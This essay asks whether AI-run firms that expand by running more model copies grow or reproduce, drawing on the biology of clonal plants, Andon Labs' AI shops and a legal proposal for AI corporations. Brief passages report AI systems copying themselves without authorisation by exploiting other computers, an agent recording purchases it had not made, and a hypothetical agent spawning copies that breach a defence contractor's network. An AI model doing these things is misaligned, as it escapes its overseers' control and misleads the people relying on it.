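# Growth or reproduction: how to count AI-run firms that expand by running more copies

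## Firms run by AI and why the growth question arises

An AI-run firm is a business in which AI systems make the operating decisions and do most of the work, regardless of who legally owns it. A few small ones exist, and some writers expect large ones. Unlike other businesses, an AI-run firm can expand by running more copies of the model that already does its work. A bakery that needs more workers must find and train them. If an AI-run firm goes from one hundred copies to several hundred, it may have become a bigger firm. But the added copies may instead make up new firms, in which case the original firm has reproduced.

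Philosophers of biology have long argued over the same distinction between growth and reproduction in plants and animals that spread by sprouting or budding. It matters because, on the standard account, natural selection works on things that reproduce, so they must decide what counts as a new individual before they can say what selection favours. Few writers have applied the distinction to AI-run firms.

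The definition leaves out ownership because a firm can be run by AI in practice while people hold every legal office in it. *Looking back from 2041*, an imagined history posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an economy in which AI systems run most new companies although nearly every country still requires a human board of directors. The post presents this as one possible course of events, not a forecast. The AI-run businesses that exist today have the same legal structure, with a human-owned company behind each one.

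### AI-run businesses in 2026

The best-documented cases come from Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that puts AI agents in charge of real shops. (An agent is an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending emails or placing orders.) The company started with a small shop in the office of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic concluded from that 2025 trial that Claude made too many mistakes to run the shop successfully. In April 2026 Andon Labs gave an agent named Luna a corporate credit card, internet access and a budget of $100,000, and told it to design and open a shop in San Francisco, choose the stock and hire the staff (The Star, *A real-life Terminator*, 2026). Another agent, Mona, runs a café in Stockholm. In these businesses, a lead agent acts as chief executive, and sub-agents handle procurement, customer communications and logistics (Lichtenberg,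 *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, 2026).

Lichtenberg reports that Lukas Petersson, who heads Andon Labs, says the shops have no human decision-makers. This is mostly right, but Luna does not make every decision alone. In August it dismissed an employee who had come late to 17 of 23 shifts, but only after Andon Labs had prompted it to look up its own rules on lateness and consider whether the worker was a good fit. A post under Luna's name, *On Running a Real Business*, describes an agent that makes most daily decisions without human input and takes the harder ones to "the Board". People also do the physical work, and Andon Labs is their legal employer. The shops therefore meet the definition's requirement on decisions better than its requirement on work. A firm that sold only software or analysis would be a clearer example.

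The shops have not made money. In May, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*, the café had taken in a little over $5,700 since mid-April and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of more than $21,000, though one-time set-up costs explain much of the spending. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reported in November that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many of those days, its token costs, the fees for text the model reads and writes, matched or exceeded its revenue. When a reporter visited the San Francisco shop in September, it had no customers and was losing money fast (Slashdot, *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store*, 2026). These results are weak evidence about AI-run firms in general. Petersson counts shops and cafés among the harder cases because they involve contractors, baristas and city regulators, and he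 thinks AI can already run a vending-machine business. He guesses that AI will be able to run something like Walmart in two years.

According to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026), another startup, Skyfall, intends to buy an operating business and make an AI its chief executive. The AI would have real power and the task of doubling revenue.

One trial shows why an AI-run firm might run more copies of its agent. Andon Labs had an agent called Vendo take orders from about 25 Fortune journalists before a conference. Faced with dozens of requests at once, Vendo lost track of several, recorded purchases it had not made, and then ordered everything the night before. Petersson said that an agent does very well with a single task but gets "a bit overwhelmed" by a hundred in parallel. An obvious remedy is to spread the requests over many copies, which would raise the question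 of whether the firm had grown or reproduced.

Andon's two shops have not expanded that way. Andon Labs set up both, so neither founded the other. They also use different models. The Star reports that Luna runs on Claude, and Daily Sabah reports that Mona runs on Google's Gemini. The shops are sister businesses in the commercial sense because they have the same owner, but neither passed anything on to the other as a parent would.

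### What copying duplicates

"Copying an AI worker" can mean several things, and they differ in how much the copy receives.

A model's weights are the stored numbers, set by training, that determine how it behaves. An instance is one running copy of the model with its own working context, which consists of the instructions, messages and recent results it is using. Many instances can run from one set of weights, so starting another takes computing power but doesn't necessarily require copying the weights. Two instances with the same weights can still act differently if, for example, one has a landlord's letter in its context and the other has a month of sales figures.

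Suppose an instance has spent a week bargaining with a coffee supplier. A fresh instance started from the same weights would have the same bargaining skill but no record of the negotiation. A fork, which is a new instance started from the current state of a running one, would have the full record because it inherits context as well as weights. The original and the fork would then diverge as they received different messages.

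Agents that work for months also have a long-term memory, made up of notes and files kept outside the model. These notes can be lost while the weights stay unchanged, which is roughly what happened to Luna. It had written an employee handbook under which three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days would bring a formal warning. The handbook then "disappeared" from its memory, as Andon Labs put it, and for weeks Luna forgave an employee who came in late. Whoever starts a new instance must decide whether it will share the existing notes or get its own copy. If instances share one set, each can read what the others write. Separate copies soon diverge, and after a year two groups of instances with identical weights might work from different handbooks.

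Running more copies of an AI does not copy the firm's accounts or contracts. A second instance with the firm's bank password spends from the same balance. Luna's shop has a three-year lease, and a thousand more instances of Luna would still share that one lease until somebody signed a second with a landlord.

Some parts of an AI-run firm can be copied almost at will, while others must be acquired anew each time. Someone who adds a hundred instances can connect them to the firm's existing memory, bank account and contracts, give them new ones, or mix the two. The computers do much the same thing in every case, so we can't tell whether a firm has grown or had offspring just from the fact that it has "made copies of itself".

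### Firms that copy workers, managers and teams

*What fully automated firms will look like* (Patel, 2025) gives the fullest account of expansion by copying. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host, developed the essay with the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. It describes a future in which AI can do basically anything a person can. Patel argues that hiring and training limit today's firms, but a firm whose workers are software can buy more computing power and use it to run more copies of the best ones. Google, for example, might run a million AI software engineers, each with the skill and tacit knowledge of its most gifted engineer, and might replace its 30,000 middle managers with copies of a single AI chief executive.

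Patel also imagines firms copying whole teams. A firm could put copies of a small group that has worked well together on a thousand projects at once, so the unit that multiplies becomes "whatever collection of talent has proven most effective". Patel extends this idea to whole firms, drawing on the essayist Gwern Branwen, who asks why, if some companies are so much better than others, their clones have not taken over the economy. Branwen answers that companies consist of people, whom nobody can copy, so a company cannot pass on its culture or competence intact, but Patel thinks that AI firms can.

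The essay moves between growth and reproduction without settling on either. In some places the copies stay inside the firm, and Patel reasons that firms will probably become much larger than they are now because identical copies can communicate so easily. Elsewhere a successful worker serves as the template for "a new descendant organization". Patel also suggests that a firm might run an evolutionary process among its own departments, giving more capital and computing power to those that perform well, which would put a competing population inside a single company. The central AI in Patel's picture constantly sends out specialised copies and reabsorbs what they have learned, so the copies would be unusual as offspring.

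Patel is "25% sure" that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work. One of its premises is that an additional top engineer will cost "pennies" once the first exists. This fits poorly with present evidence from the Stockholm café, where the running costs of one AI manager can use up a day's revenue. But the café has very few customers and the essay is about much more capable systems, so the comparison shows only that a copy must earn enough to cover its running costs. The cost of copying affects how fast AI-run firms will expand, but not whether the expansion is growth.

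### The three conditions for natural selection

Patel claims that AI firms will be "selected-for at unprecedented speed". Whether that is so depends on what selection requires. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin gave the classic statement, which has three conditions:

- **Variation:** the members of a population differ from one another.
- **Inheritance:** offspring tend to resemble their parents more than they resemble the rest of the population.
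- **Differences in reproductive output:** members with some traits leave more offspring than members with others.

Suppose some AI-run firms check every invoice twice and the rest check once. If the firms that double-check start more new firms than the others, and the new firms keep the habit, double-checking will become more common, even if nobody intends or notices it.

Each of the conditions depends on a way to tell parent from offspring. Reproductive output is a count of offspring, and inheritance is a comparison between a parent and its offspring. Suppose a firm that double-checks its work adds several hundred instances, all of which also double-check. If the new instances are offspring, inheritance is very strong. If they are parts of the firm, their similarity is not inheritance, just as the likeness between a person's left and right hands is not.

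Identifying variation also depends on whether a firm has grown or reproduced, because the relevant variation is among individual firms. An observer can record differences without knowing where anything came from, but must know which instances belong to which firm to count those differences as variation among firms. Suppose a group of instances has started checking only once while the rest of its firm still checks twice. If the group began through reproduction, it is a new firm that differs from its parent. Otherwise, it is part of one firm with inconsistent habits.

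Not everyone agrees that evolution by natural selection requires parents and offspring. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023), of the Center for AI Safety, restates Lewontin's second condition as "retention": later versions must tend to resemble earlier ones. This resemblance can arise in any way, including through imitation or reuse of the same training data. Hendrycks appeals to the Price equation, a general formula for how the average value of a trait changes over time, which requires similarity between one iteration and the next but no copying or reproduction. Some theorists go further. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* presents a computer model in which things that alter their own surroundings evolve without reproducing.

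Looser conditions shift the difficulty but do not remove it. Anyone who applies the Price equation must still link each item in the later population to the item it came from. The equation does not determine whether a linked item is the earlier item's offspring or the same item grown older, or whether a firm that has grown to several times its size should count once or several times.

Hendrycks uses the conditions to argue that selection will act on AI agents because they differ in goals and abilities, retain features of earlier agents and spread at different rates. *Evolvable AI* (2026), by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, applies similar conditions and distinguishes two settings. In "breeder" scenarios people set the standard of success and control which systems reproduce, while in "ecosystem" scenarios selection arises from an open environment. The philosopher Maarten Boudry objects that *Evolvable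 AI* overstates how close a dangerous form of such evolution is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answer in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that AI systems have already replicated without explicit prompting and have copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in other computers.

The units in that dispute are AI systems. Applying the conditions to firms is a further step, and it raises the growth question because copying an instance clearly creates a second instance, but it is unclear whether this also creates a second firm.

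### Two firms and an aspen grove

Two hypothetical firms, A and B, each start with 100 instances, and every instance a firm adds runs from the weights that firm began with. Some years later, A is a single firm of 800 instances, while B has become four firms of 100 instances each, the original and three offspring. Did A do better because it has more instances, or did B do better because it has produced more firms?

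A is ahead if we count instances, but B is ahead if we count firms. The difference may not matter much to an investor, since profits add up the same way however many companies earn them. It does matter to anyone who wants to predict what AI-run firms will be like after many rounds of expansion, because A tends to enlarge itself while B tends to found new firms, and which tendency is winning depends on what we count.

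The description of B also assumes that its three new firms are separate from the old one. All four run from the same weights and may do the same work in the same way, so a skeptic could call them one firm in four places. Conversely, if A's 800 instances keep separate memories and seldom deal with one another, A may be closer to many small entities than to one large one.

Aspens present the same difficulty. A wood of seemingly separate aspens may be one root system with many trunks, all grown from a single fertilised egg. Botanists call the whole a genet and each trunk a ramet. Whether a new trunk counts as growth or as a new individual depends on whether one is counting genets or ramets.

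## Whether shared genes or shared weights make many copies one individual

Many biologists would settle the aspen case by counting genets. In their view, a clone that sends up new trunks is only growing, however far it spreads, and a new individual begins only with a new fertilised egg. An equivalent rule for AI would replace genes with weights. A firm would then never reproduce by adding instances, since each new instance would run from weights the firm already had.

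The usual example of the puzzle is Pando, a quaking aspen clone in Utah that looks like a forest of about 47,000 trees. Botanists call the whole clone a genet and each stem a ramet, terms that the plant ecologist John Harper made standard in a 1977 book. *Mosaic of somatic mutations in one of Earth's largest organisms, Pando*, a recent sequencing study, compared DNA from across the stand with DNA from its neighbours and confirmed that a single genet covers 42.6 hectares. A botanist can describe Pando as one genet with about 47,000 ramets, but has to choose which of the two to count when measuring how fast aspens reproduce.

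### From the oak to the dandelion

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, sets out the case for counting genets before he attacks it. He quotes the biologists Jackson and Coates, for whom genets are "the fundamental units of populations upon which natural selection acts". He also quotes Cook, who wrote in 1980 that a whole clone is one individual with a single moment of conception and a single day of death, when its last stem dies. This sounds odd to anyone standing among the trees. The argument for it starts from a case nobody disputes and moves to cases that look quite different, claiming at each step that the difference is irrelevant:

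1. An oak is one individual. Each of its branches grows from its own tip, but nobody counts the branches as separate oaks.
2. An aspen clone has a different shape from an oak, and its connections run underground where nobody sees them. Neither fact should change how many individuals there are, so the clone is one individual too.
3. A violet spreads by runners, thin stems that creep along the ground and take root at a distance. Runners break easily and each new plant has its own roots, but the violet produces them by the same kind of growth. Ariew and Lewontin conclude that if a tree is an individual, so are all the ramets of a violet taken together.
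4. A dandelion can make seeds without sex, and each seedling then carries its parent's genes. The resulting plants never share a stem or a root. Janzen argued in 1977 that they are still parts of one long-lived individual, whose parts drift about as seeds, take root, divide and die.

Janzen called the dandelion clone "a very large tree with no investment in trunk". On this view, a large clone can live in one piece or as scattered parts, and which is better depends on where its resources are.

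The steps carry over to AI-run firms with little change. A hundred instances on one rack of computers, with a common memory and bank account, are surely one firm. They are still one firm when spread over three data centres, since the network cables connecting them are simply hidden from customers, as roots are hidden from view. If some of them then form a branch office with its own notes and an unreliable link to headquarters, the arrangement is roughly the violet's. Finally, if a stranger downloads the same weights, rents a computer and opens a business that never contacts the first one, that business corresponds to the dandelion seed. A follower of Janzen would have to call it part of the original firm.

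Each step is plausible, but the argument can also be run in reverse. Someone could start with the dandelion, where every rooted plant lives and dies on its own, go back through the violet and the aspen, and end by calling the oak a colony of branches. This reading has some support, because every branch of an oak is a separate site of sexual reproduction. Anyone who starts from the oak instead needs a reason to think that scattered plants are parts of one thing. The usual reason is that they have the same genes.

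### Bacteria, twins and the demand for genetic novelty

This reason seems to rest on the principle, which Godfrey-Smith spells out, that nothing is a new individual unless it differs genetically from its parent. He applies it to a dish of dividing bacteria. If one cell goes through ten rounds of division without a mutation, the principle implies that the resulting 1,024 cells are one scattered bacterium that has grown, not reproduced. If a second strain in the same dish has produced only 64 cells, an ordinary biologist would say that the first strain had reproduced faster, but a defender of the principle can't. The principle also implies that viruses reproduce only when they mutate or recombine, and that a pair of identical human twins is one person growing in two places.

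Godfrey-Smith argues that the kind of reproduction natural selection needs cannot require genetic novelty, because bacteria and viruses clearly evolve by natural selection. He puts little weight on how strange the twins case sounds.

A defender could limit the principle to plants and animals, and Godfrey-Smith explains why it appeals there. When a single cell divides, there is clearly one more cell, but when a many-celled thing gets bigger, it may be unclear whether anything new has appeared. Sex is a convenient sign that something has, since a child with two parents can't be the continuation of both. But a sign that is convenient in some lineages is a poor basis for a general account, and AI-run firms are very different from those lineages.

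Shared weights don't make many firms one firm, for the same reason that shared genes don't make many bacteria one bacterium. In the earlier example, firms that check every invoice twice pass the habit on to the firms they found. Suppose the whole trade rents one model from one developer, and each founder passes on the habit in a copy of its memory. After some years double-checking is the norm, even though every firm has used the same weights throughout. The habit spread because firms with it produced more firms with it. If shared weights made all these businesses one firm, no firms would have been founded and there would have been no population for selection to act on.

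The rule also goes wrong in the opposite direction, by counting one firm as two. An AI-run firm may replace its model with a newer one and keep its lease, customers, memory and debts. If weights settled the matter, the replacement would end the old firm and start a new one.

### Two copies of one type

The objection about bacteria rests on a distinction philosophers draw between types and tokens. A type is a kind or pattern, and a token is a particular thing that fits it. The word "banana" contains three tokens of the letter type *a*. Godfrey-Smith writes that reproduction "is a matter of tokens", so if one living thing produces another, there are two of them, even if the second is a perfect duplicate.

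People who count a genet as one individual need not be confusing types with tokens. They claim that an aspen's trunks are parts of one token, as fingers are parts of one hand, which is a stronger claim than that the trunks are tokens of one type. Shared genes show only that the trunks are of one type, so a further argument has to show that they are parts of one token. The same is true of AI instances with shared weights. They are of one type, but two rival shops could be run by such instances without being parts of any larger whole.

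Separate processes may still belong to one firm, just as a human body is one human although it contains trillions of distinct cells, most of them produced by the division of other cells. Counting firms requires first deciding what counts as one. When an AI-run firm starts its hundred-and-first instance, whether there is also one more firm depends on how the new instance is related to the others, which can't be determined by counting processes.

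Physical separation also doesn't settle whether copies are one individual. Godfrey-Smith notes that ramets can stay joined for years while exchanging very little and hardly needing one another, so a connection may mean less than it seems to. Software is even less tied to particular hardware. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that a single conversation with a language model can jump between chips in different parts of the world. An instance may thus run on many machines, and may share any of them with a competitor's instances.

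The two rejected answers give very different counts for the hypothetical firms described earlier. Firm A grew to 800 instances, while firm B became four firms of 100 instances each. If copies with the same weights are one individual, B is one firm of 400 with no offspring, and if A and B license the same model, they are together one firm of 1,200. If each running process is an individual, there are 1,200 firms. Neither answer captures the difference in how A and B expanded.

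### How much the ramets of a clone differ

Even in plants, "genetically identical" is only approximately true. Cells make errors when they copy their DNA, and each growing tip passes its errors on to the tissue it forms. Biologists call the resulting patchwork mosaicism. Godfrey-Smith estimates its extent in a human body. At about 3 errors per ten billion bases copied, and with six billion bases in a cell, each division introduces about 1.8 changes, so two cells that are each 40 divisions away from their common ancestor should differ in about 2 × 40 × 1.8 = 144 places. An oak's branches may have been growing separately for hundreds of years, and distant parts of an aspen clone for thousands.

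The best measurements come from eelgrass, a flowering plant that forms underwater meadows by branching. For *Somatic genetic drift and multilevel selection in a clonal seagrass* (2020), Yu, Boström and colleagues sequenced the whole genomes of 24 ramets from one large genet in Finland. They found more than 7,000 mutations that had spread to every cell of a ramet, and described the ramets as targets of selection in their own right.

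Yu, Renton and colleagues (2024), in *A somatic genetic clock for clonal species*, explain how a mutation in one cell can spread through a whole plant. The growing tip of an eelgrass shoot has some 7 to 12 stem cells in its outer layer, and only three or four of them form a new shoot. A mutation carried by one stem cell in ten may be missing from the new shoot, or it may be in one of three founding cells. After a few rounds of branching, it has usually either vanished or reached every cell. Such mutations build up at a steady rate, so they can be used as a clock. Yu and colleagues calibrated theirs on cultivated genets known to be 4 and 17 years old, then dated 15 wild ones. Most were under 40 years old, but the Finnish one was estimated at 1,403. An Estonian genet was estimated to be 352 years old, although its three sampled ramets stood within about 20 metres of each other, so the spread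 of a clone is a poor guide to how long its parts have been diverging.

Yu and colleagues keep both counts. They describe populations of ramets nested inside a population of genets, and treat both as real.

The evidence from Pando is weaker. *Mosaic of somatic mutations* sampled leaves on a 50-metre grid, 89 of them from inside the clone, and identified 3,942 apparent mutations that had arisen since the original seed. Across the whole clone, nearby trees shared hardly more of these mutations than distant trees did (the correlation between sharing and distance was −0.02). The pattern was clearer among leaves taken a few metres apart, where the correlation was −0.44. The study estimates that Pando is between 12,000 and 37,000 years old.

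Much of this may be noise. *Mosaic of somatic mutations* sequenced only a fraction of the genome, at low depth, and reports that either it missed about 80% of the real mutations or only 20% of those it found are real, in which case roughly 790 are. One of the two reviewers for the journal eLife suspected a large share of false positives, and the journal's assessment calls the evidence on age and distance "incomplete". An earlier study of other aspen clones, *Aging in a Long-Lived Clonal Tree*, examined only 14 stretches of DNA, in 719 ramets from 20 clones, but counted a mutation only if two repeat tests confirmed it. It also found that individual ramets had acquired mutations. So aspen ramets do differ genetically, but nobody yet knows by how much in Pando.

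These differences don't show that ramets are individuals, because the parts of an ordinary tree also differ genetically. *Somatic selection shapes mutation accumulation in Citrus sinensis* reports deep sequencing of 28 leaf samples from a single 149-year-old orange tree in California, which turned out to be a genetic mosaic. Mosaicism removes one reason for calling a clone one thing, that its parts are genetically the same, but leaves open whether the parts are individuals.

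The differences do supply the raw material for selection. Godfrey-Smith asks us to suppose that a strawberry's ramets vary, that some produce more new ramets than others, and that each passes its distinctive traits on to the ramets it produces. The strawberry patch then has everything Darwinian change requires. If someone calls ramet production "growth" or merely "reproduction-like", he replies that reproduction-like processes are enough.

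### A grape with two ancestries

Pinot meunier, a traditional champagne grape, is a clone that keeps its internal genetic differences as it spreads. Growers have propagated it by cuttings for hundreds of years, so every vine is a ramet. The growing tip of each grapevine shoot has three layers of cells, and each layer produces its own tissues and more cells of the same layer. A mutation spread through the outermost layer of a vine closely related to Pinot noir, making the plant smaller, changing its leaves and causing its grapes to ripen earlier. The inner layers did not have the mutation. Since a cutting includes all three layers, each new vine has the same mixture of mutant and non-mutant cells.

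According to Godfrey-Smith, an outer-layer cell in a French vine is more closely related to the outer-layer cells of a vine in New Zealand than to the inner-layer cells beside it. The last common ancestor of all these cells probably lived in medieval France. Sorting the cells into individuals by genetic closeness would produce one individual made of outer layers and another made of inner layers, each spread across the world's vineyards, and no vine would count as an individual.

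An AI-run firm could easily have the same structure. It might use one model to bargain with suppliers and another, from a different developer, to write to customers, then found a second firm that uses both models. The bargaining agents in the two firms would have the same weights, while the bargaining and letter-writing agents within each firm would have no common origin. Sorting by weights would group the two bargaining agents together and the two letter-writing agents together, so neither firm would be counted. Yet the firms, not these groups, hold the leases, win or lose customers, and found or fail to found further firms. This seems to be the clearest reason not to identify firms by their weights.

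### What could play the part of mosaicism

Shared weights are easier to defend as a mark of identity than shared DNA in one respect. A computer can copy a file without error and verify the copy, so the thousandth copy of a set of weights can match the first exactly, whereas an old oak inevitably becomes a genetic mosaic. The objection that sameness is only an idealisation therefore has little force against weights taken by themselves.

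Differences can still build up among a firm's instances in at least three ways. These differences matter for evolution only to the extent that later instances inherit them.

Context changes fastest, but an instance's context is normally lost when the instance stops. Most differences in context are like a mutation confined to an aspen leaf. The leaf falls in autumn without passing the mutation on, because aspens spread by their roots. A fork is the exception, because it inherits its predecessor's context.

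Long-term memory lasts longer and spreads more easily. Luna's memory lost the employee handbook. If someone had then used that memory as the starting point for ten more shop managers, all ten would have been lenient about lateness because of an accident nobody had noticed. This would closely resemble a mutation in a root. But if all of a firm's instances read and write a single memory, a change reaches all of them at once, so they will not diverge in this respect. Nothing in a plant works quite like this, because a mutation in one trunk can't change the DNA of another.

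Fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on a narrower body of material, changes its weights, and every instance started from the new weights inherits the change. Under a rule that identified firms by their weights, a company that fine-tuned its sales agents on a month of its own emails would have created a new firm inside its sales department. An unrelated business using the original weights would still be part of the old firm.

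A firm could thus become a mosaic, with departments working from different handbooks and slightly different weights, and still be one firm, as the orange tree is still one tree. The contest among departments that Patel imagines could then act on inherited differences, whether or not the firm as a whole had ever reproduced.

### Several candidates for the AI individual

The comparison between AI systems and aspens is not new. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, made it in *The Pando Problem* (2025), an essay on what people refer to when they say that "an AI" schemes or wants to preserve itself. With a human, the body, the mind and the motives all come in one package, so nobody needs to ask which of them climbed the mountain. Kulveit argues that with AI systems they come apart, and that intuitions drawn from plants often serve better than intuitions drawn from people. The essay offers several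 things that could count as the individual:

- **A conversation:** the counterpart that a user deals with in one exchange, which takes shape in response to that exchange.
- **A model:** everything that runs from one set of weights. Kulveit thinks this is the most common choice in AI safety, for example when people ask whether a model could copy itself out of its developer's computers.
- **A model family:** a series of updated models that keep a name and a fairly constant character.
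- **A character:** a stable personality, such as the one called Claude. One set of weights can support several characters, and further training could probably recreate one character on different weights.
- **All AIs together:** systems with similar training may act alike without any plan, as a loosely coordinated whole.

Kulveit does not choose one answer, writing of Pando that "there isn't an obvious unique answer" and that different considerations favour different ones. To show why the question matters in practice, Kulveit suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and making the hands fence. A genuine fight is very hard to produce because the person moving the hands knows what each will do. Kulveit concludes that predictions about how AIs will behave towards one another depend on who the players are. For AI-run firms, this suggests that two businesses running on the same weights might compete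 less fiercely than two human rivals would, even if they have separate owners. That would affect how selection works among them, but they would still be two firms, because individuals can refuse to compete without becoming one individual.

Kulveit's list does not include the firm. A reader's comment under *The Pando Problem* comes closest, proposing systems in which several agents hand work to one another and leave notes for their successors. The agents may run on different models and have different characters, and the commenter thinks such a system perhaps "resembles an organization more closely" than anything on the list. Andon Labs' shops, which have lead agents and sub-agents, fit this description fairly well.

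Another online essay, *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”*, distinguishes between having the same model, sharing a context and sharing a reward, the score that training uses to shape behaviour. Two different models could take turns in one conversation and receive a single score for the result, and so share context and reward but not weights. Or two instances of one model could work on separate halves of a mathematics problem and receive a joint score, and so share weights and reward but not context. A firm's profit might act as a shared reward for instances that have little else in common. If so, shared profit would be better evidence than shared weights that the instances belong to one firm, though it would not show when the firm had begun or what it had come from.

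### Counting for liability and counting for evolution

Lawyers also have to decide how to count copies. *How to Count AIs*, by two law professors and a philosopher, opens with a householder in 2030 who lets an AI agent improve a slow internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult other companies' models and direct a group of cheaper agents. Three months later the FBI calls, because some part of this system has connected the house to a defence contractor's network. Arbel and colleagues ask whether the original and its copies are one agent, because they began as duplicates, or eighteen, because each had its own task and memory.

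They split the problem into two parts, which they call thin and thick identity. Thin identity links an AI's action to a human who can answer for it. Thick identity divides the AIs themselves into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can reward or penalise the right one. They think the law can't rely on thin identity alone and will also need to influence agents directly, because even a careful owner can't foresee or supervise everything an agent does.

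Thick identity depends on the structure of agents' goals, as an example with identical twins shows. Suppose Anna gets the blame whenever she or her twin, Betty, misbehaves. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty, so the law must treat them as two agents. But if each twin is content as long as either one gets what she wants, Anna will happily confess to Betty's crimes and hand over her property to keep it from Betty's creditors. Only a penalty that falls on both will deter them, so for this purpose the twins are a single agent.

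Since goals are hard to observe inside a swarm of AIs, Arbel and colleagues propose a legal device that would lead the AIs to sort themselves into coherent units. An "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, would have publicly recorded human owners and be run by AIs. It could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its acts would have legal effect only with a digital certificate. The owner would give the certificate to a managing AI, which could use it to grant limited powers to others. A manager that gave wide powers to AIs with different goals would risk losing the A-corp's money and computing power, so managers would have reason to choose their subordinates carefully. A-corps that chose badly would run out of resources and "die". Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to behave as coherent agents that respond to the threat of damages.

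Counting by shared goals is reasonable for liability, if AIs respond to incentives as the proposal assumes. There is no reason to expect the result to match a count made for evolution, which depends on descent. If the twins Anna and Betty share all their goals, a court should treat them as one agent, but their mother still had two daughters. If Anna has three children and Betty has none, a biologist who counted the sisters as one would miss that difference in reproduction.

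A firm can contain more legal persons than evolutionary individuals, or fewer. An owner with one AI-run business in ten cities might register ten A-corps, so that a lawsuit in one city could not reach the money held in the others. The instances, the shared memory and the daily work would stay the same, so it would be strange to say that the business had produced nine offspring. Conversely, one A-corp might contain several groups of instances that had each founded further groups and passed on their own handbooks. A court could properly hold that A-corp liable as a unit even if someone studying evolution would count a population inside it.

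The proposal's selection argument does not bring the two counts together, because the selection it describes works by elimination. Badly organised A-corps fail and well-organised ones remain, which can happen without any A-corp producing another. A public register of owners would be enough for a court to identify whom to pursue. To trace descent among A-corps, the register would also have to record which earlier A-corp, if any, supplied each new one with its memory, working methods and first money.

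## Tests for telling reproduction from growth

If offspring need not differ genetically from their parents, something else has to separate reproduction from growth. Godfrey-Smith starts from the everyday idea that in reproduction, one or more existing individuals produce a new individual of broadly the same kind. This excludes growth, which produces no new individual, and nest-building, because a nest is not a bird. It also excludes cases where an individual arises without definite parents.

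Every part of this description has problem cases among plants, sea creatures and viruses, so Godfrey-Smith loosens it. For evolutionary purposes, he thinks it is enough to know "who came from who, and roughly where one begins and another ends". He expects some cases to lie partway between reproduction and growth, and he offers three features for judging where a case lies.

### Simple, collective and scaffolded reproducers

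The marks apply to only some of the things that reproduce. In a later textbook chapter, *Individuals*, Godfrey-Smith divides reproducers into three groups. A simple reproducer, such as a bacterium, contains its own machinery for reproducing, though it still needs food and a suitable temperature. A scaffolded reproducer relies on machinery outside itself. For example, a virus reproduces only by entering a cell, which copies the viral genes and makes the protein coats of new virus particles. Genes are also scaffolded, because cells copy them. A collective reproducer has parts that can reproduce largely from their own resources. Examples include humans, whose cells divide, and honey bee colonies.

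The boundaries between the groups are not sharp. The cells of plants and animals contain mitochondria, which supply them with energy and descend from bacteria that once lived freely. Mitochondria still multiply partly independently of the cell's own division, and when a cell divides, they end up in one daughter cell or the other more or less at random. Such a cell is mostly a simple reproducer but also a little like a collective one.

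The puzzle about growth arises for collectives but not for single cells. Godfrey-Smith's example is a buffalo herd that gets bigger and then splits in two. We could say that the herd has reproduced, or that only the buffalo have and they now happen to stand in two groups. Though the second answer sounds sensible, the same reasoning would imply that no human has ever reproduced, because a birth would only be cells dividing and arranging themselves. Treating humans and herds differently therefore requires an explanation of how they differ.

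### Bottleneck, specialisation and integration

Godfrey-Smith's answer is that humans have three features that herds lack, and that each comes in degrees.

A bottleneck is a stage at which the life cycle narrows to something small, most clearly a single cell, before building up again. The biologists John Bonner and Richard Dawkins had both stressed its importance. The organisms before and after a bottleneck count as different individuals, whether or not the genes have changed. This reverses Janzen's verdict on the dandelion, because each seedling begins as one cell and is therefore an offspring rather than a detached piece of its parent.

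Bottlenecks matter for evolution because they make development start again. A mutation in the first cell of an acorn can affect every part of the oak that grows from it, while a mutation in one twig of a mature oak affects only what grows from that twig. A lineage that regularly returns to a single cell can therefore produce new variants of the whole body. A bottleneck also leaves the cells of the new body very similar to one another, which limits the effect of selection among them.

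An aspen trunk that sprouts from a root has what Godfrey-Smith calls "a partial fresh start". It begins from a group of cells, which is a wider bottleneck than one cell but still far smaller than the tree it will become. The new trunk has to build its own branches and leaves, and a mutation in the founding cells can affect much of it. But if the founding cells differ from one another, the new trunk can inherit the mixture, as each cutting of Pinot meunier does.

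The width of the bottleneck varies a good deal among plants that spread in this way. A new eelgrass shoot starts from three or four cells. The philosopher Ellen Clarke (2012) points out in *Plant individuality* that a fern's growing tip develops from a single cell at its apex, which acts as a bottleneck even when the plant is only extending itself. So the appearance of a runner or a root sprout does not show how fresh a start the new plant has had.

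Reproductive specialisation is a division between parts that can give rise to new wholes and parts that cannot. In mammals, a small group of cells, the germ line, is set aside early in life to make eggs and sperm. The remaining cells, the soma, can divide but do not naturally produce a new animal. In a honey bee colony, the queen and the drones reproduce and the workers do not.

This division limits what selection among the parts can achieve. *Individuals* quotes an estimate by the biologists Austin Burt and Robert Trivers that about a trillion cell divisions occur in a human body each day, with roughly one error for every billion DNA letters copied. Every possible single-letter mutation therefore occurs somewhere in the body hundreds of times a day. Some of these mutations make a cell divide faster than its neighbours, but if the cell is in the liver, all its descendants will still die when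 the body does. Whether a cell joins the germ line depends mostly on its position in the embryo and hardly at all on its vigour. Godfrey-Smith says that such cells have been partly "de-Darwinized", meaning that they still vary, reproduce and pass on their traits, but this can have little evolutionary effect.

This division is much weaker in plants. An oak has no germ line set aside in advance, so a mutation that arises in a branch can reach the acorns on that branch. According to Clarke, the biologist Leo Buss found that ordinary body tissue can to some extent give rise to new organisms in 27 of 50 major groups of living things, so animals with a strict germ line are less typical of life than they may seem.

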